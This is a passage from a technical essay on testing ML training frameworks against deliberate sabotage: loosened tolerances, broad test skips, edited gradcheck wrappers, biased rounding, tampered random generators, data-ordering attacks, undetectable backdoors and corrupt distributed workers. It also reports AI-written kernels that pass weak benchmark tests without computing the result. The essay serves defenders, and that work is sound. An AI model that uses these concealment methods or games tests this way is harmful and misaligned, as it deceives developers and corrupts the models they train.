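They then recorded the inputs that each operator received during one training step of four models, and ran the kernels on those inputs. Depending on the model, only 80% to 84% of the kernels that had passed OpInfo also passed on all the recorded inputs. The paper does not separate wrong numbers from crashes and compiler errors, which are obvious, so the share of kernels with silent bugs is probably smaller than 16% to 20%. After TritorX revised the kernels using the recorded inputs, 87% to 100% passed.

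These were new kernels for an unusual chip, so the failure rate may not apply to patches for mature GPU code. But the language model repeatedly adjusted each kernel until it passed a known set of tests, and a saboteur who has read the tests could do the same. Inputs recorded from a real training run are harder to prepare for, especially if the maintainers keep them private and replace them regularly. They also have the shapes, formats and sizes that matter in practice. Any company that trains its own models could record them.

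One of the kernels printed in the paper, for layer normalization, has the kind of problem that small samples can miss. It was presumably among those that passed. It computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This is algebraically correct and needs only one pass through the data, but it subtracts two numbers that can be almost equal.

The true variance of the values 9,999 and 10,001 is 1. The mean of their squares is 100,000,001, but the kernel works in fp32, which rounds this to 100,000,000. The square of the mean is also 100,000,000, so the kernel computes a variance of 0. It then adds a small constant, 0.00001 by default, to avoid dividing by zero, and outputs about −316 and 316 instead of −1 and 1.

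Few layers in a real model receive numbers like these, and there is no evidence that this kernel harmed one. But someone could switch an existing kernel to this formula in good faith and truthfully say the new version is faster. Adding one sample input with a large mean and a small spread would expose the problem.

In slides for a 2026 conference, Hammond and colleagues concluded that generated kernels are "only as good as their tests" and called for much more comprehensive testing. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, extends testing beyond single operators by also checking the whole model's accuracy. Hammond and colleagues also expect AI to write more kernels than people can review, and want an automated process without human review. Under such a process, anyone who could weaken the tests could get a bad kernel accepted.

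### Changes to the tests themselves

The records and tolerances are ordinary source code, so a patch that alters an operator can also alter its tests. Raising rtol from 0.001 to 0.1 in the x³ example would increase the allowance from 0.00301 to 0.30001, and the faulty gradient of 3.006 would pass. The submitter might explain the change by saying that the test failed at random on a new GPU, which does happen.

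An OpInfo skip can disable more tests than it appears to. A developer can limit a skip to one test, device or data type, but any limit left blank matches everything. A skip that names only a data type therefore disables every generated test of that operator for that data type. Reviewers should ask for the narrowest skip that solves the problem.

An expected failure is usually better than a skip, because the test still runs and reports an error if it passes. Mike Ruberry, a PyTorch developer, converted many skips to expected failures in one large cleanup. But an expected failure can also hide a new fault, because the test was already failing.

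Some edits to an OpInfo record would be less visible than a skip. They could change which part of an operator's output gradcheck examines, wrap the operator in another function before the check, or allow differences between repeated runs. Removing a sample input also removes every test that used it. Other settings are harder to abuse because the tests verify them. A test should fail if a record omits a data type that the operator supports or, since Ruberry's cleanup, wrongly lists the operator as having no gradient.

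The cleanup also extended gradcheck to every input that needs a gradient, which suggests that the generated tests had been skipping some of them. For layer normalization, those inputs include the learned scale and offset as well as the data. Ruberry also corrected errors in many records. An operator can therefore be poorly tested even if it has a record and passes all its tests.

Shared test code deserves the most protection. PyTorch's own tests call gradcheck through a wrapper that sets some options for them. PyTorch's *Internal gradcheck wrapper in testing._internal that sets certain flags to True* describes how adding this wrapper turned on an extra check in many places at once. An edit to the wrapper could turn checks off just as widely, without changing any operator's record.

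The most useful safeguard would be to run the old tests on the new code. If a patch changes both an operator and its tests, the project's automated system could restore the test files from before the patch, run them, and show the reviewer what fails. Running the last release's tests too would help if an earlier patch had already loosened the tolerance. The system could also list every test that no longer runs, since those tests wouldn't appear among the failures.

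Old tests will sometimes fail for good reasons, such as a deliberate change in behavior or a faster kernel that rounds differently. A second person who knows the operator should then approve the test change separately from the code change. If the test change loosens a tolerance, the author should report the errors of both the old and new code, measured on the same inputs and hardware. The test was probably too strict if the old code already exceeded the original tolerance, but if only the new code exceeds it, the author needs to explain where the extra error comes from.

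## How much deliberate error fits inside a numerical tolerance?

Even if nobody has loosened the tolerance, a test that uses PyTorch's default settings will pass when every number in a bf16 result is 1.6% too high. The harm these errors could do depends less on their size than on whether they cancel out.

### Why tests need a tolerance

Besides adding numbers in different orders, correct GPU kernels can give slightly different results because some fuse a multiplication with an addition, which rounds once instead of twice. Results also depend on the GPU. Measurements in *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) suggest that when multiplying matrices, NVIDIA's A100 cuts off the lowest digits of its running total after every 8 products, and its RTX PRO 6000 after every 16. A test that required exact equality could therefore pass a correct kernel on one GPU and fail it on the other.

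PyTorch provides a function for such comparisons, `torch.testing.assert_close`. Like gradcheck, it allows an error of atol + rtol × |expected value|, and its defaults depend on the number format:

| Format | rtol | atol | Allowed error if the expected value is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 |
| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.0000139 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00301 |
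| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.04801 |

If the two results have different formats, the function uses the larger tolerances. Formats missing from PyTorch's list, such as fp8, get a tolerance of zero, so anyone testing an fp8 kernel has to choose their own bound. The default tolerances have some basis in measurement, since a comment beside them in Android's copy of the PyTorch source links to an analysis of logged test runs.

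Very small numbers can be off by much more, relative to their size, than the 3 in the table. If a gradient should be 0.000001, an fp32 result of zero or -0.000001 would pass, because the absolute tolerance is ten times the size of the gradient.

### How bounds become looser

Machine learning tests are often flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. This makes it harder to tell from the tests whether a patch broke something (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020). An easy remedy is to widen a test's numerical tolerance until it stops failing.

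*FLEX*, by Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, tries to make the choice of tolerance less arbitrary. It applies extreme value statistics to the results of correct runs to estimate how far a correct result might vary. In a trial on 35 tests from 21 projects, it proposed new bounds for 28 tests. Developers had accepted 9 of the 19 submitted patches by the time of the ESEC/FSE 2021 conference. The method assumes that the current code is correct, so if the code already contained a bug, the new bound would allow for its effects.

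In a 2023 ICSE paper, Xia, Dutta and colleagues warned of the opposite problem. To avoid false alarms, developers often set bounds too loosely and may miss serious bugs.

Shi searched the history of the test code in 11 GPU kernel libraries and found 125 commits that appeared to loosen a tolerance and 70 that appeared to tighten one. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for search errors, Shi estimated about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening. Nearly half of the relative tolerances for bf16 (178 of 397) were at least as loose as PyTorch's default.

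Some tolerances are very loose. One test in Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000, which would make sense only if the outputs were enormous. vLLM, a library for running language models, had a test with both tolerances set to 0.5 that missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory. The loose tolerance was only part of the reason, as the test also compared just one small slice of the output. Shi ran the faulty kernel on better inputs, compared the whole output, and caught the bug in 75 of 80 runs even with a tolerance of 0.5.

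None of this suggests sabotage. But loosening a bound is such a routine edit that a malicious one would not stand out.

### Size and direction

Suppose a computation has an error of 0.001 at each of 10,000 steps. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. A test that checks one step with a tolerance of 0.002 would pass in both cases.

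Errors can also add up in one direction in correct code. In an example from Shi, a kernel multiplies 4,096 ones by about 1.00586 and adds the results. Rounding to bf16 changes the multiplier to 1.00781, so the same error of 0.00195 occurs 4,096 times and the total is 4,128 instead of 4,120. Independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.125. The actual error of 8 is still well within the default bf16 tolerance of about 66.

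### Why an error inside the tolerance may do no harm

Most large language models train with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam's update rule, with m for the running average of a weight's gradient and v for that of its squared gradient, is:

change in weight = −step size × m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, often 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. If a fault multiplies every gradient by c, then m becomes c × m and √v becomes c × √v, so c almost cancels out of the ratio. With a steady gradient of 0.01, the weight moves by 0.999999 times the step size, and if a fault halves that gradient, the weight moves by 0.999998 times the step size. The missing factor of 2 in the one-weight model, which used a simpler optimizer, would hardly matter with Adam.

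Because Adam treats each weight separately, the same is true if each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own constant factor. The cancellation is weaker if the factor changes during training, since the running averages take time to adjust. It is also weaker if the gradients are as small as ε, or if the framework clips gradients, which means shrinking them whenever their overall size exceeds a limit.

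An error generally has to be selective or directional to do damage under Adam. A selective error changes how much some examples or steps count relative to others, as the wrong average in gradient accumulation did. A directional error keeps pushing weights in the same direction.

Even a directional error can be harmless, because training counteracts it. In the one-weight model, the average gradient at weight w is 10w − 19, so training settles at w = 1.9, where the gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradient by 1.01 doesn't change that point. Adding 0.001 to every gradient moves the point only to 1.8999, even though the added errors sum to 10 over 10,000 steps. As the weight drifts, the true gradient grows until it balances the error.

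If the loss were a thousand times flatter, the average gradient would be 0.01w − 0.019 and the same error would move the weight by 0.1. But because the loss would be so flat, that move would raise it by only 0.00005. A small constant error in the gradient is therefore unlikely to do much harm unless it triggers something that makes the error grow.

### When rounding errors build up in attention

Such a process has accidentally ruined real training runs. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. FlashAttention is a widely used set of GPU kernels that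 compute attention in blocks, without storing the full table of scores.

For more than two years, people had reported that GPT-2 training with FlashAttention in bf16 could run normally for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced one such failure to rounding that favored one direction.

Softmax first gives the highest-scoring token a provisional weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get a weight of 1, and the kernel adds their values unchanged. Suppose both values lie between −2 and −4, where bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32, so it often falls exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers. Ordinary rounding would send about half of these sums each way. But small negative contributions from other tokens push the sum just past halfway,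 so it rounds to the more negative number. In Qiu and Yao's example, the halfway point is −4.703125, the sum is −4.70399, and the result is −4.71875.

When the sum of the two values is already a bf16 number, rounding removes the small contributions and causes a much smaller error in the other direction. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the output is too negative on average.

The backward pass multiplies this output by the gradient from later layers to get a correction term. In the affected parts of the model, both tended to be negative, so the error in the correction term was usually positive. This error changed the weights that produce the queries in nearly the same direction for every token and at every step. The weights grew abnormally large and training collapsed.

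Qiu and Yao have strong evidence for this explanation because they replayed the same data in the same order and changed one thing at a time. Turning off the division into blocks did not prevent the failure. The failure still occurred when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and replacing FlashAttention in that layer alone prevented it. Computing the attention output in fp32 also prevented it, even for only six of the model's twelve attention heads. When they modified softmax so that tied tokens no longer got a weight of exactly 1, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps. But they studied only GPT-2 and left larger models and other formats to future work.

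*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) later reported a related failure that is harder to notice. The researchers trained a model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradients grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than the 1.665 reached by a matching run with fp32 attention, yet the program never crashed or produced a NaN. When they froze the model partway through training and recomputed the backward pass of just two attention layers in fp32, the gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100.

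The gradient errors were traced to two causes. One was a fused multiply-add in softmax, which developers had known about since 2024 but had treated as a problem only for extreme inputs. Fixing it stopped the gradients from exploding, but in the affected layers the typical error in the query gradient was still 219% of the gradient's size. The final loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 too high, so a stable run with a normal-looking loss is weak evidence that the gradients are right.

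The other cause was a broken cancellation. The gradients of a token's attention scores should add up to zero, so anything that all the keys have in common cancels out of the query gradient. In a small example from the paper, the four score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. Rounding to bf16 changes the first to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. All four keys contain 65,536 in the same position, and the kernel multiplies by 1/8, so one entry in the query gradient is −24 instead of 0. Rounding changes the first score gradient by only 0.3%, far below the default bf16 tolerance.

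Wrong gradients led to larger keys, which made the gradients more wrong. Chen and colleagues fixed this by restoring the zero sum, which made each training step take 4.7% longer, compared with 33% for an optimized version of fp32 attention. The final loss matched that of the fp32 run. In their experiments, Qiu and Yao's released code stopped the model from learning properly within the first few billion tokens, so Qiu and Yao's fix may not transfer to other models.

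*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) traces collapses in low-precision attention to several sources of error, and *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) examines how the copy of a value that the backward pass reads can affect training.

A saboteur would find it hard to plan such a failure, because it depends on how a particular model develops over billions of tokens. The main lesson for defenders is that tests need more than ordinary random inputs, which alone would have revealed nothing wrong with FlashAttention-3's query gradient. Across 58 synthetic cases, the gradient's median error was 0.26%, but the largest was 4,794%.

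### Weak acceptance tests for generated kernels

Research on AI-written kernels has measured how much a loose test can miss. The best-known benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks and compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs. It originally set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), it now uses 0.0001 for fp32 but still uses 0.01 for fp16 and bf16.

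One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes even at the tighter setting. Two AI-written kernels in that paper passed this task without computing the softmax.

Poorly chosen test inputs can hide errors just as a loose tolerance can. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some KernelBench tasks give the same answer for almost any input. One task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero, but KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so the answer is always zero. After adding better test cases, the researchers concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

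*Measuring the Checker* gives the most detailed evidence. It scored KernelBench's test, at the original tolerance of 0.01, on 7,384 planted faults that at least one valid input could expose. The test missed 16.9% of them overall, but it missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and 78.6% of precision faults, such as keeping a running total in fp16. Many precision faults cause errors smaller than the tolerance, so running the same test more often would not catch them.

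Kernels that were not deliberately broken have similar problems. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, re-examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had accepted. They found 1,487 that passed the standard test but failed at least one of their stricter checks, and only 14 that failed the standard test but passed all the stricter checks. They report that 39.5% of the kernels were broken in a way that no tolerance would make acceptable. Most of those had replaced a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number, though some may never have been meant to handle NaNs or infinities. Without the check for such replacements, the figure is 8.7%.

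These tests are weaker than the full set that a PyTorch patch has to pass. The results matter for training frameworks mainly because a project that accepts AI-written kernels might reuse a benchmark's test as its own.

### Stronger tests and their costs

The simplest improvement is a more accurate reference. Tests often compare a bf16 kernel with PyTorch's bf16 result, which can be the less accurate of the two. In one case Shi examined, the correct gradient was 0.00146491. Liger-Kernel's result was 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bf16 result was 0.0018158, about 24% too high. The test then fails an accurate kernel, and a developer may respond by loosening the tolerance. Computing the reference in fp64 removes this problem and takes little compute on the small arrays that most tests use.

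Better inputs help at least as much. *Measuring the Checker* found that two inputs per task, one random and one chosen to expose likely faults, caught 98.0% of the planted faults. They caught 94.8% of the faults that were not used to choose the inputs, still more than KernelBench's five random inputs caught. Input shapes matter as well as values. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, a softmax kernel with faulty padding passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at sizes chosen to leave a partly filled tile.

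More extreme inputs can make a test less reliable. If large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, rounding can dominate the answer even in a correct kernel. In *Measuring the Checker*'s reconstruction, one published recipe for random testing rejected correct kernels 107 times for this reason. Developers therefore need to try each new input on kernels they already trust.

A project can also set tolerances by calculating how much error rounding should cause. With Shi's tool, numoracle, a developer describes the intended computation and where the kernel rounds, and the tool derives a separate error bound for each number in the output. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four kinds of fixed tolerance, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. For some extreme inputs, its result was inconclusive. Each check took about 21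 milliseconds, and the descriptions for Liger-Kernel's operators were 10 to 29 lines long. Reviewers would need to check these descriptions carefully, because numoracle would accept an extra rounding step if a saboteur had listed it there.

Shah and Shrestha use a simpler formula, in which the allowed error grows with the square root of the number of terms in a sum. A sum of 10,000 terms is allowed 10 times as much error as a sum of 100 terms, whereas a linear bound would allow 100 times as much. The square-root bound still allows for independent errors but leaves less room for errors that all have the same sign.

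Basing bounds on measured noise is easier but less reliable. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) runs a correct kernel many times and sets the bound at 1.5 times the error that 95% of cases stay below. According to Shah and Shrestha, this raised the share of faulty runs detected from 73% to 82%, with 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs. When Shi set bounds this way and applied them to later runs on different inputs, the bounds rejected 31% to 41% of correct results. Measured bounds should therefore come from inputs like those in the test. A similar method can set thresholds for a whole training step.

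All of these tests limit the size of an error, but a project could also test whether errors lean in one direction. Suppose rounding typically changes each number by 0.2%, up or down at random. Averaged over 10,000 numbers, these errors shrink to about 0.002%, so a consistent bias of 0.1% would be obvious even though no single number looks wrong. The added check requires almost no extra computing, because the existing test already has both sets of numbers.

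Correct kernels can be biased too. Shi found one whose gradient was off in the same direction in every run, and matrix multiplications on both GPUs were biased toward zero. A sensible test would therefore compare the old and new kernels' average errors on the same inputs, and reviewers would ask the author to explain any change. Reviewers could also check exact rules, such as that attention-score gradients add up to zero. Neither check would catch a bias that appears only on untested inputs.

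Large computations are easier to test in pieces. *MKEvolve* (2026) found that for several bf16 operations in a row, every fixed tolerance either rejected correct results or missed bugs, partly because later operations can absorb earlier errors. Checking each operation separately avoids this problem but requires a reference for each one, and a fused kernel may not expose its intermediate values.

Few projects can run every test on every patch. *AutoKernel* (2026) starts with a test that takes less than a second, then tries 8 to 10 input configurations in three number formats, followed by difficult values, repeated runs and awkward sizes. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that searches for faster kernels, ran its robustness check on only 2.6% of candidates but on 94.9% of those that set a new record.

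Anyone who loosens a tolerance should leave the reason next to it in the code, where later reviewers will see it. A reviewer may find a change from 0.01 to 0.02 reasonable. But five such doublings, perhaps by different people over several years, would bring the tolerance to 0.32, and without a record nobody would have approved the total increase. An automated check could compare each tolerance with its original value and require a second approval once it had grown more than, say, fourfold.

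## Why are changes to randomness and communication harder to test?

A tolerance helps only when a test has a correct value to compare the output with. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero and scales up the rest, so there is no single correct output for each value. At a dropout rate of 10%, for example, a 9 can correctly become either 0 or 10. Communication between GPUs has correct results, but a test that runs on one GPU never computes them.

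### Where the random numbers come from

Besides initialization, data order and dropout, training can use random numbers for augmentation and stochastic rounding. Augmentation alters the training examples to add variety, for example by cropping or flipping images. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest numbers that the format can store, and is more likely to pick the closer one. With stochastic rounding, the bf16 weight that stayed at 256 through 100 additions of 1 would instead reach 356 on average, because each addition would raise it by either 2 or 0 with equal odds. If faulty code rounded up 60% of the time, the average would be 376, but each step would still give one of the two permitted results.

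A pseudorandom generator computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, a generator always produces the same sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reports that PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister generator on the CPU and Philox on the GPU. The same seed therefore gives different numbers on each, so random operators can't be tested by comparing GPU output with CPU output.

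The Mersenne Twister updates an internal state as it generates numbers. Philox is counter-based, so it computes each number from a key and a position. A GPU thread can therefore compute the millionth number without computing the ones before it, but the code has to give every thread its own positions. If two dropout layers used the same key and positions, they would drop values in the same places, though each layer would look fine on its own.

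### Fixed streams and statistical tests

A fixed-stream test runs a random number generator from a known seed and compares the output with stored numbers. GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, tests a counter-based generator this way, with inputs that include all zeros, all ones and the digits of pi. The test fails if any of the compared numbers change, even slightly. But it cannot show that the stored numbers were correct, and a legitimate speedup can also change the sequence. Developers then have to replace the stored numbers, which gives someone the same chance to hide a deliberate change as replacing golden values does.

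A statistical test draws many numbers and checks their distribution. If dropout should keep 90% of values, 1,000 draws should keep about 900, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Code that kept 80% would fall short by more than ten standard deviations. If the code kept 89.9%, the test would need about 810,000 draws for the gap to reach three standard deviations. A bias 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many draws to detect.

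PyTorch seems to run statistical tests on more of its random number generation than Prabhu and colleagues report. They say it tests only a module that no machine learning function uses, but PyTorch's *RNG infrastructure improvements (#37984)* added Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for five distributions, including the uniform and the normal, to a main test file. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of draws below each value and the share expected in theory.

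Larger test suites exist for the random number generators. NVIDIA reports that its version of Philox passed all 160 statistics in the BigCrush suite, which took more than three hours of CPU time. Running BigCrush on every patch would be too slow, but it is reasonable for a patch that changes the generator.

Statistical tests usually run from a fixed seed so that they don't fail at random. According to notes in PyTorch's tests, a developer may increase the seed by one if a legitimate change to the generator makes a test fail, but needing to do so more than once probably means something is wrong. A faulty sampler that failed for half of all seeds would have a 75% chance of passing with the first seed or the next. Running the test with 100 new seeds would reveal the fault, because a correct sampler should fail about once at a 1% threshold and this one would fail about 50 times.

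### The duplicated seed

The best-known accidental bug involving randomness in PyTorch code would have passed both kinds of test. PyTorch can prepare training examples in several worker processes at once, and many people wrote augmentation code that drew random numbers from NumPy. On systems that create workers by copying the main process, each worker started with NumPy's random number generator in the same state, so the workers produced identical sequences.

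*tips on randomness of pytorch* (2020) shows this with two workers and four examples, each a random digit. The output was 6, 6, 4, 4, because each worker drew a 6 and then a 4. In real training, pairs of different images would get the same crop, and the model would train on less variety than its developers intended.

That post dates from May 2020, but the bug became widely known only in April 2021, when Tanel Pärnamaa described it on Reddit. Pärnamaa had downloaded more than 100,000 PyTorch projects from GitHub and kept those that used NumPy's random numbers with several workers and were simple enough to analyze. More than 95% of these selected projects had the bug, as did PyTorch's own tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Pärnamaa noted that the effect on the final model was sometimes minimal, and *the quest for prng* argued that the behavior was "not a bug, but a feature".

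The obvious fix, giving each worker a different seed, solved only part of the problem. The workers then differed from one another, but PyTorch normally shuts them down after each epoch (one pass through the data). The new workers started from the same states as the old ones, so every epoch repeated the same "random" crops.

PyTorch then began seeding NumPy in each worker automatically. A worker's seed now depends on the main process's generator and the worker's number, according to PyTorch's source code. To support older NumPy versions, developers considered giving NumPy the same seed as Python's built-in generator. The two generators share an algorithm and would have produced the same sequence, so the developers derived a separate seed for NumPy, according to PyTorch's *Add generate_state for NumPy seeding*.

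Each worker's numbers were good on their own, so only comparing them between workers could reveal the bug. A suitable test would load a small dataset with two workers for two epochs, draw numbers from a large range, and fail if any sequence repeated. Apache TVM, a machine learning compiler, has a similar test. It checks that when a program splits one random stream into several, the new streams differ from each other and from the original.

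### Changing the order of the data

The order of training examples matters because each update changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed. In the one-weight model, the gradient is 18w − 30 for the first example and 2w − 8 for the second. Starting at 2 with a step size of 0.01 and training on one example at a time, the weight ends at 1.9812 if the first example comes first and at 1.9728 if the second does. This gap of 0.0084 grows with the square of the step size, so with a step size of 0.1 it is 100 times larger, or 0.84.

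In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack that leaves every training example unchanged. They assumed the attacker controls how the software groups examples into batches. The attacker trains a small second model alongside the real one, uses it to estimate how hard each example is, and orders the examples by difficulty.

Reordering whole batches reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but changed a news classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When examples were also rearranged between batches, the image classifier's best accuracy was 26% to 31%, reached in the first epoch, before the attack began. The attack could also plant a backdoor by choosing ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. The trigger covered 30% of the image.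 It worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and up to 68% of the time without access.

Later results are mixed. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) provides theoretical support for the slowdown. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined whether reordering could steer training toward weights chosen in advance and judged success unlikely. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), placing a short, harmful sequence of examples first reduced accuracy modestly over five epochs, and the model kept learning. A fixed order can also greatly improve accuracy. On one task in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy and random order to 0.30%, with the same data and computing time.

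The attack by Shumailov and colleagues is poorly suited to a patch to a training framework. It needs code that scores examples by their loss, which would stand out in a function meant to shuffle them. It also uses the first epoch to collect data, but large language models often train on most of their text only once.

Grouping data into batches before shuffling is a simpler mistake and would be easier to miss. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found about 290 public files that do this, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first. Batching first changes the order of the batches but keeps the same examples together. If the data is sorted by category, each batch may contain only one category.

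An audit of the data alone would find nothing wrong in any of these cases, but the order can be checked. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes calculating the order from the dataset and a random seed, so that changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different order. A framework could log the order it used, and a separate program could recompute it.

### Tampering with the generator

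In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered NumPy's random number generator to attack randomized smoothing, a method that estimates how far an input can change before a model's answer changes. The method adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts how often the model gives each answer. The altered generator made some of the estimated distances up to 81 times too large.

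Dahiya and colleagues' results are more encouraging for defenders than their emphasis on the difficulty of detecting such changes suggests. The version that produced the 81-fold error failed a basic test, which compares the numbers of zeros and ones, on all 1,000 streams of a million bits. The two subtlest versions, whose largest errors were 18-fold and 6-fold, passed on about 300 of the 1,000 streams, while a sound generator should pass on at least 980. However, those two versions mostly went undetected on streams of up to 100,000 bits, and the US standards agency NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for this test.

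This attack involves a change to source code, although it targets the evaluation of a finished model, not training. A fixed-stream test would probably have caught it within a few dozen numbers, because anyone can compute the correct output for a given seed. Prabhu and colleagues consider an attack on the framework more powerful than one on a library it depends on, but less covert. A project should therefore run its fixed-stream tests on the installed version of NumPy as well as on its own code.

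### Backdoors that no test of the weights can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved a stronger result for a simple kind of model. Its first layer has random weights that training never changes. The model multiplies the input by these weights, takes the cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines using a second set of weights, which are trained. The sign of the total is the model's answer.

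The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks normal but depends on a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. All the terms change sign together, so the model's answer flips.

The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no efficient program can distinguish the model from one trained without it, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography rests on similar assumptions. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no difference in their statistical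 tests.

The result covers models with one hidden layer. In real networks, training changes the initial weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. Two follow-ups cover more kinds of models but don't settle this question. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a backdoor in an already trained multi-layer classifier. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires a first layer of random weights that compresses the input, which standard language models don't have.

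The setting also differs from code review, because Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted company. A reviewer can read the code that draws the weights, including the extra code that the special distribution needs. Even if the reviewer missed that code, the weights would almost certainly differ from those the standard generator produces from the stated seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which the customer supplies the random numbers.

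### How GPUs share the work

Large models train on many GPUs, and frameworks usually combine three ways of dividing the work:

| Type of parallelism | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | What should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model, with different examples | Gradients | All weights |
| Tensor | Part of each large matrix | Partial results within a layer | Weights that are not split |
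| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Results forward, gradients backward | Any weight used by two stages |

Random number generation must also match how training is divided among GPUs. Under data parallelism, the copies of the model need the same initial weights but different dropout masks. Under tensor parallelism, GPUs that hold copies of the same values must drop the same ones, while GPUs that hold different parts should apply dropout independently. A test that requires every GPU to use a different random number stream would therefore reject correct code.

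In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring and split their gradients into chunks. Each chunk travels around the ring while every GPU adds its contribution, and the total then travels around again so that all the GPUs receive it. Starting or stopping at the wrong point can leave out a contribution or add it twice.

Suppose four GPUs have gradients of 6, −4, 8 and 2. The sum is 12 and the mean is 3, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves from 2 to 1.7. If the all-reduce leaves out the 8, the mean is 4 / 4 = 1 and the new weight is 1.9. If it adds the 8 twice, the mean is 20 / 4 = 5 and the new weight is 1.5.

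Leaving one GPU out of the gradient average is harder to notice when there are more GPUs. The average of 1,024 noisy gradients typically varies from batch to batch by 1/32 as much as gradients vary between individual GPUs, since √1,024 is 32. Leaving out one GPU changes the average by roughly 1/1,024 of the variation between GPUs, or about 3% of the average's normal fluctuation.

A test on one GPU cannot catch code that sums gradients across GPUs instead of averaging them, because the sum and average of one gradient are the same. A test on two GPUs can also miss errors, such as sending data to the wrong neighbor in a ring, because each GPU's left and right neighbors are the same GPU.

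### Faults that depend on timing

Because PyTorch overlaps the all-reduce with the backward pass, code that starts the all-reduce too early may send an old value before the new gradient replaces it. Whether this happens can depend on which GPU is slightly slower, so the same code can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

PyTorch had an accidental timing fault in code that shares a random seed between processes. PyTorch's *Locking lower ranks seed recepients* explains that one process could finish receiving the seed and reach the same code again while the sending process was still on the previous round. The fix makes each process wait until all have received the seed.

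If a fault appears in one run out of 200, a single test will miss it 99.5% of the time, and about 600 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Developers can test more efficiently by delaying one GPU, then another, which can make a rare fault happen every time. They can also turn off the overlap between communication and computation and compare the gradients with and without it. If the grouping and order of the sums stay the same, the gradients should match exactly.

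### Malicious workers

Research on distributed training has long considered the possibility that some machines deliberately send false updates. In the usual setup, a central server collects updates from many workers, and defenses discard any that are far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that corrupt workers can damage training with updates that stay close to the others.

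Suppose honest workers report gradients that average 3, with a standard deviation of 10. If two of ten workers are corrupt and both report −7, each is only one standard deviation below the average, so neither looks unusual. But their errors both lower the average, whereas the honest workers' differences mostly cancel. The expected average of all ten falls from 3 to (8 × 3 − 2 × 7) / 10 = 1, which removes two-thirds of the signal.

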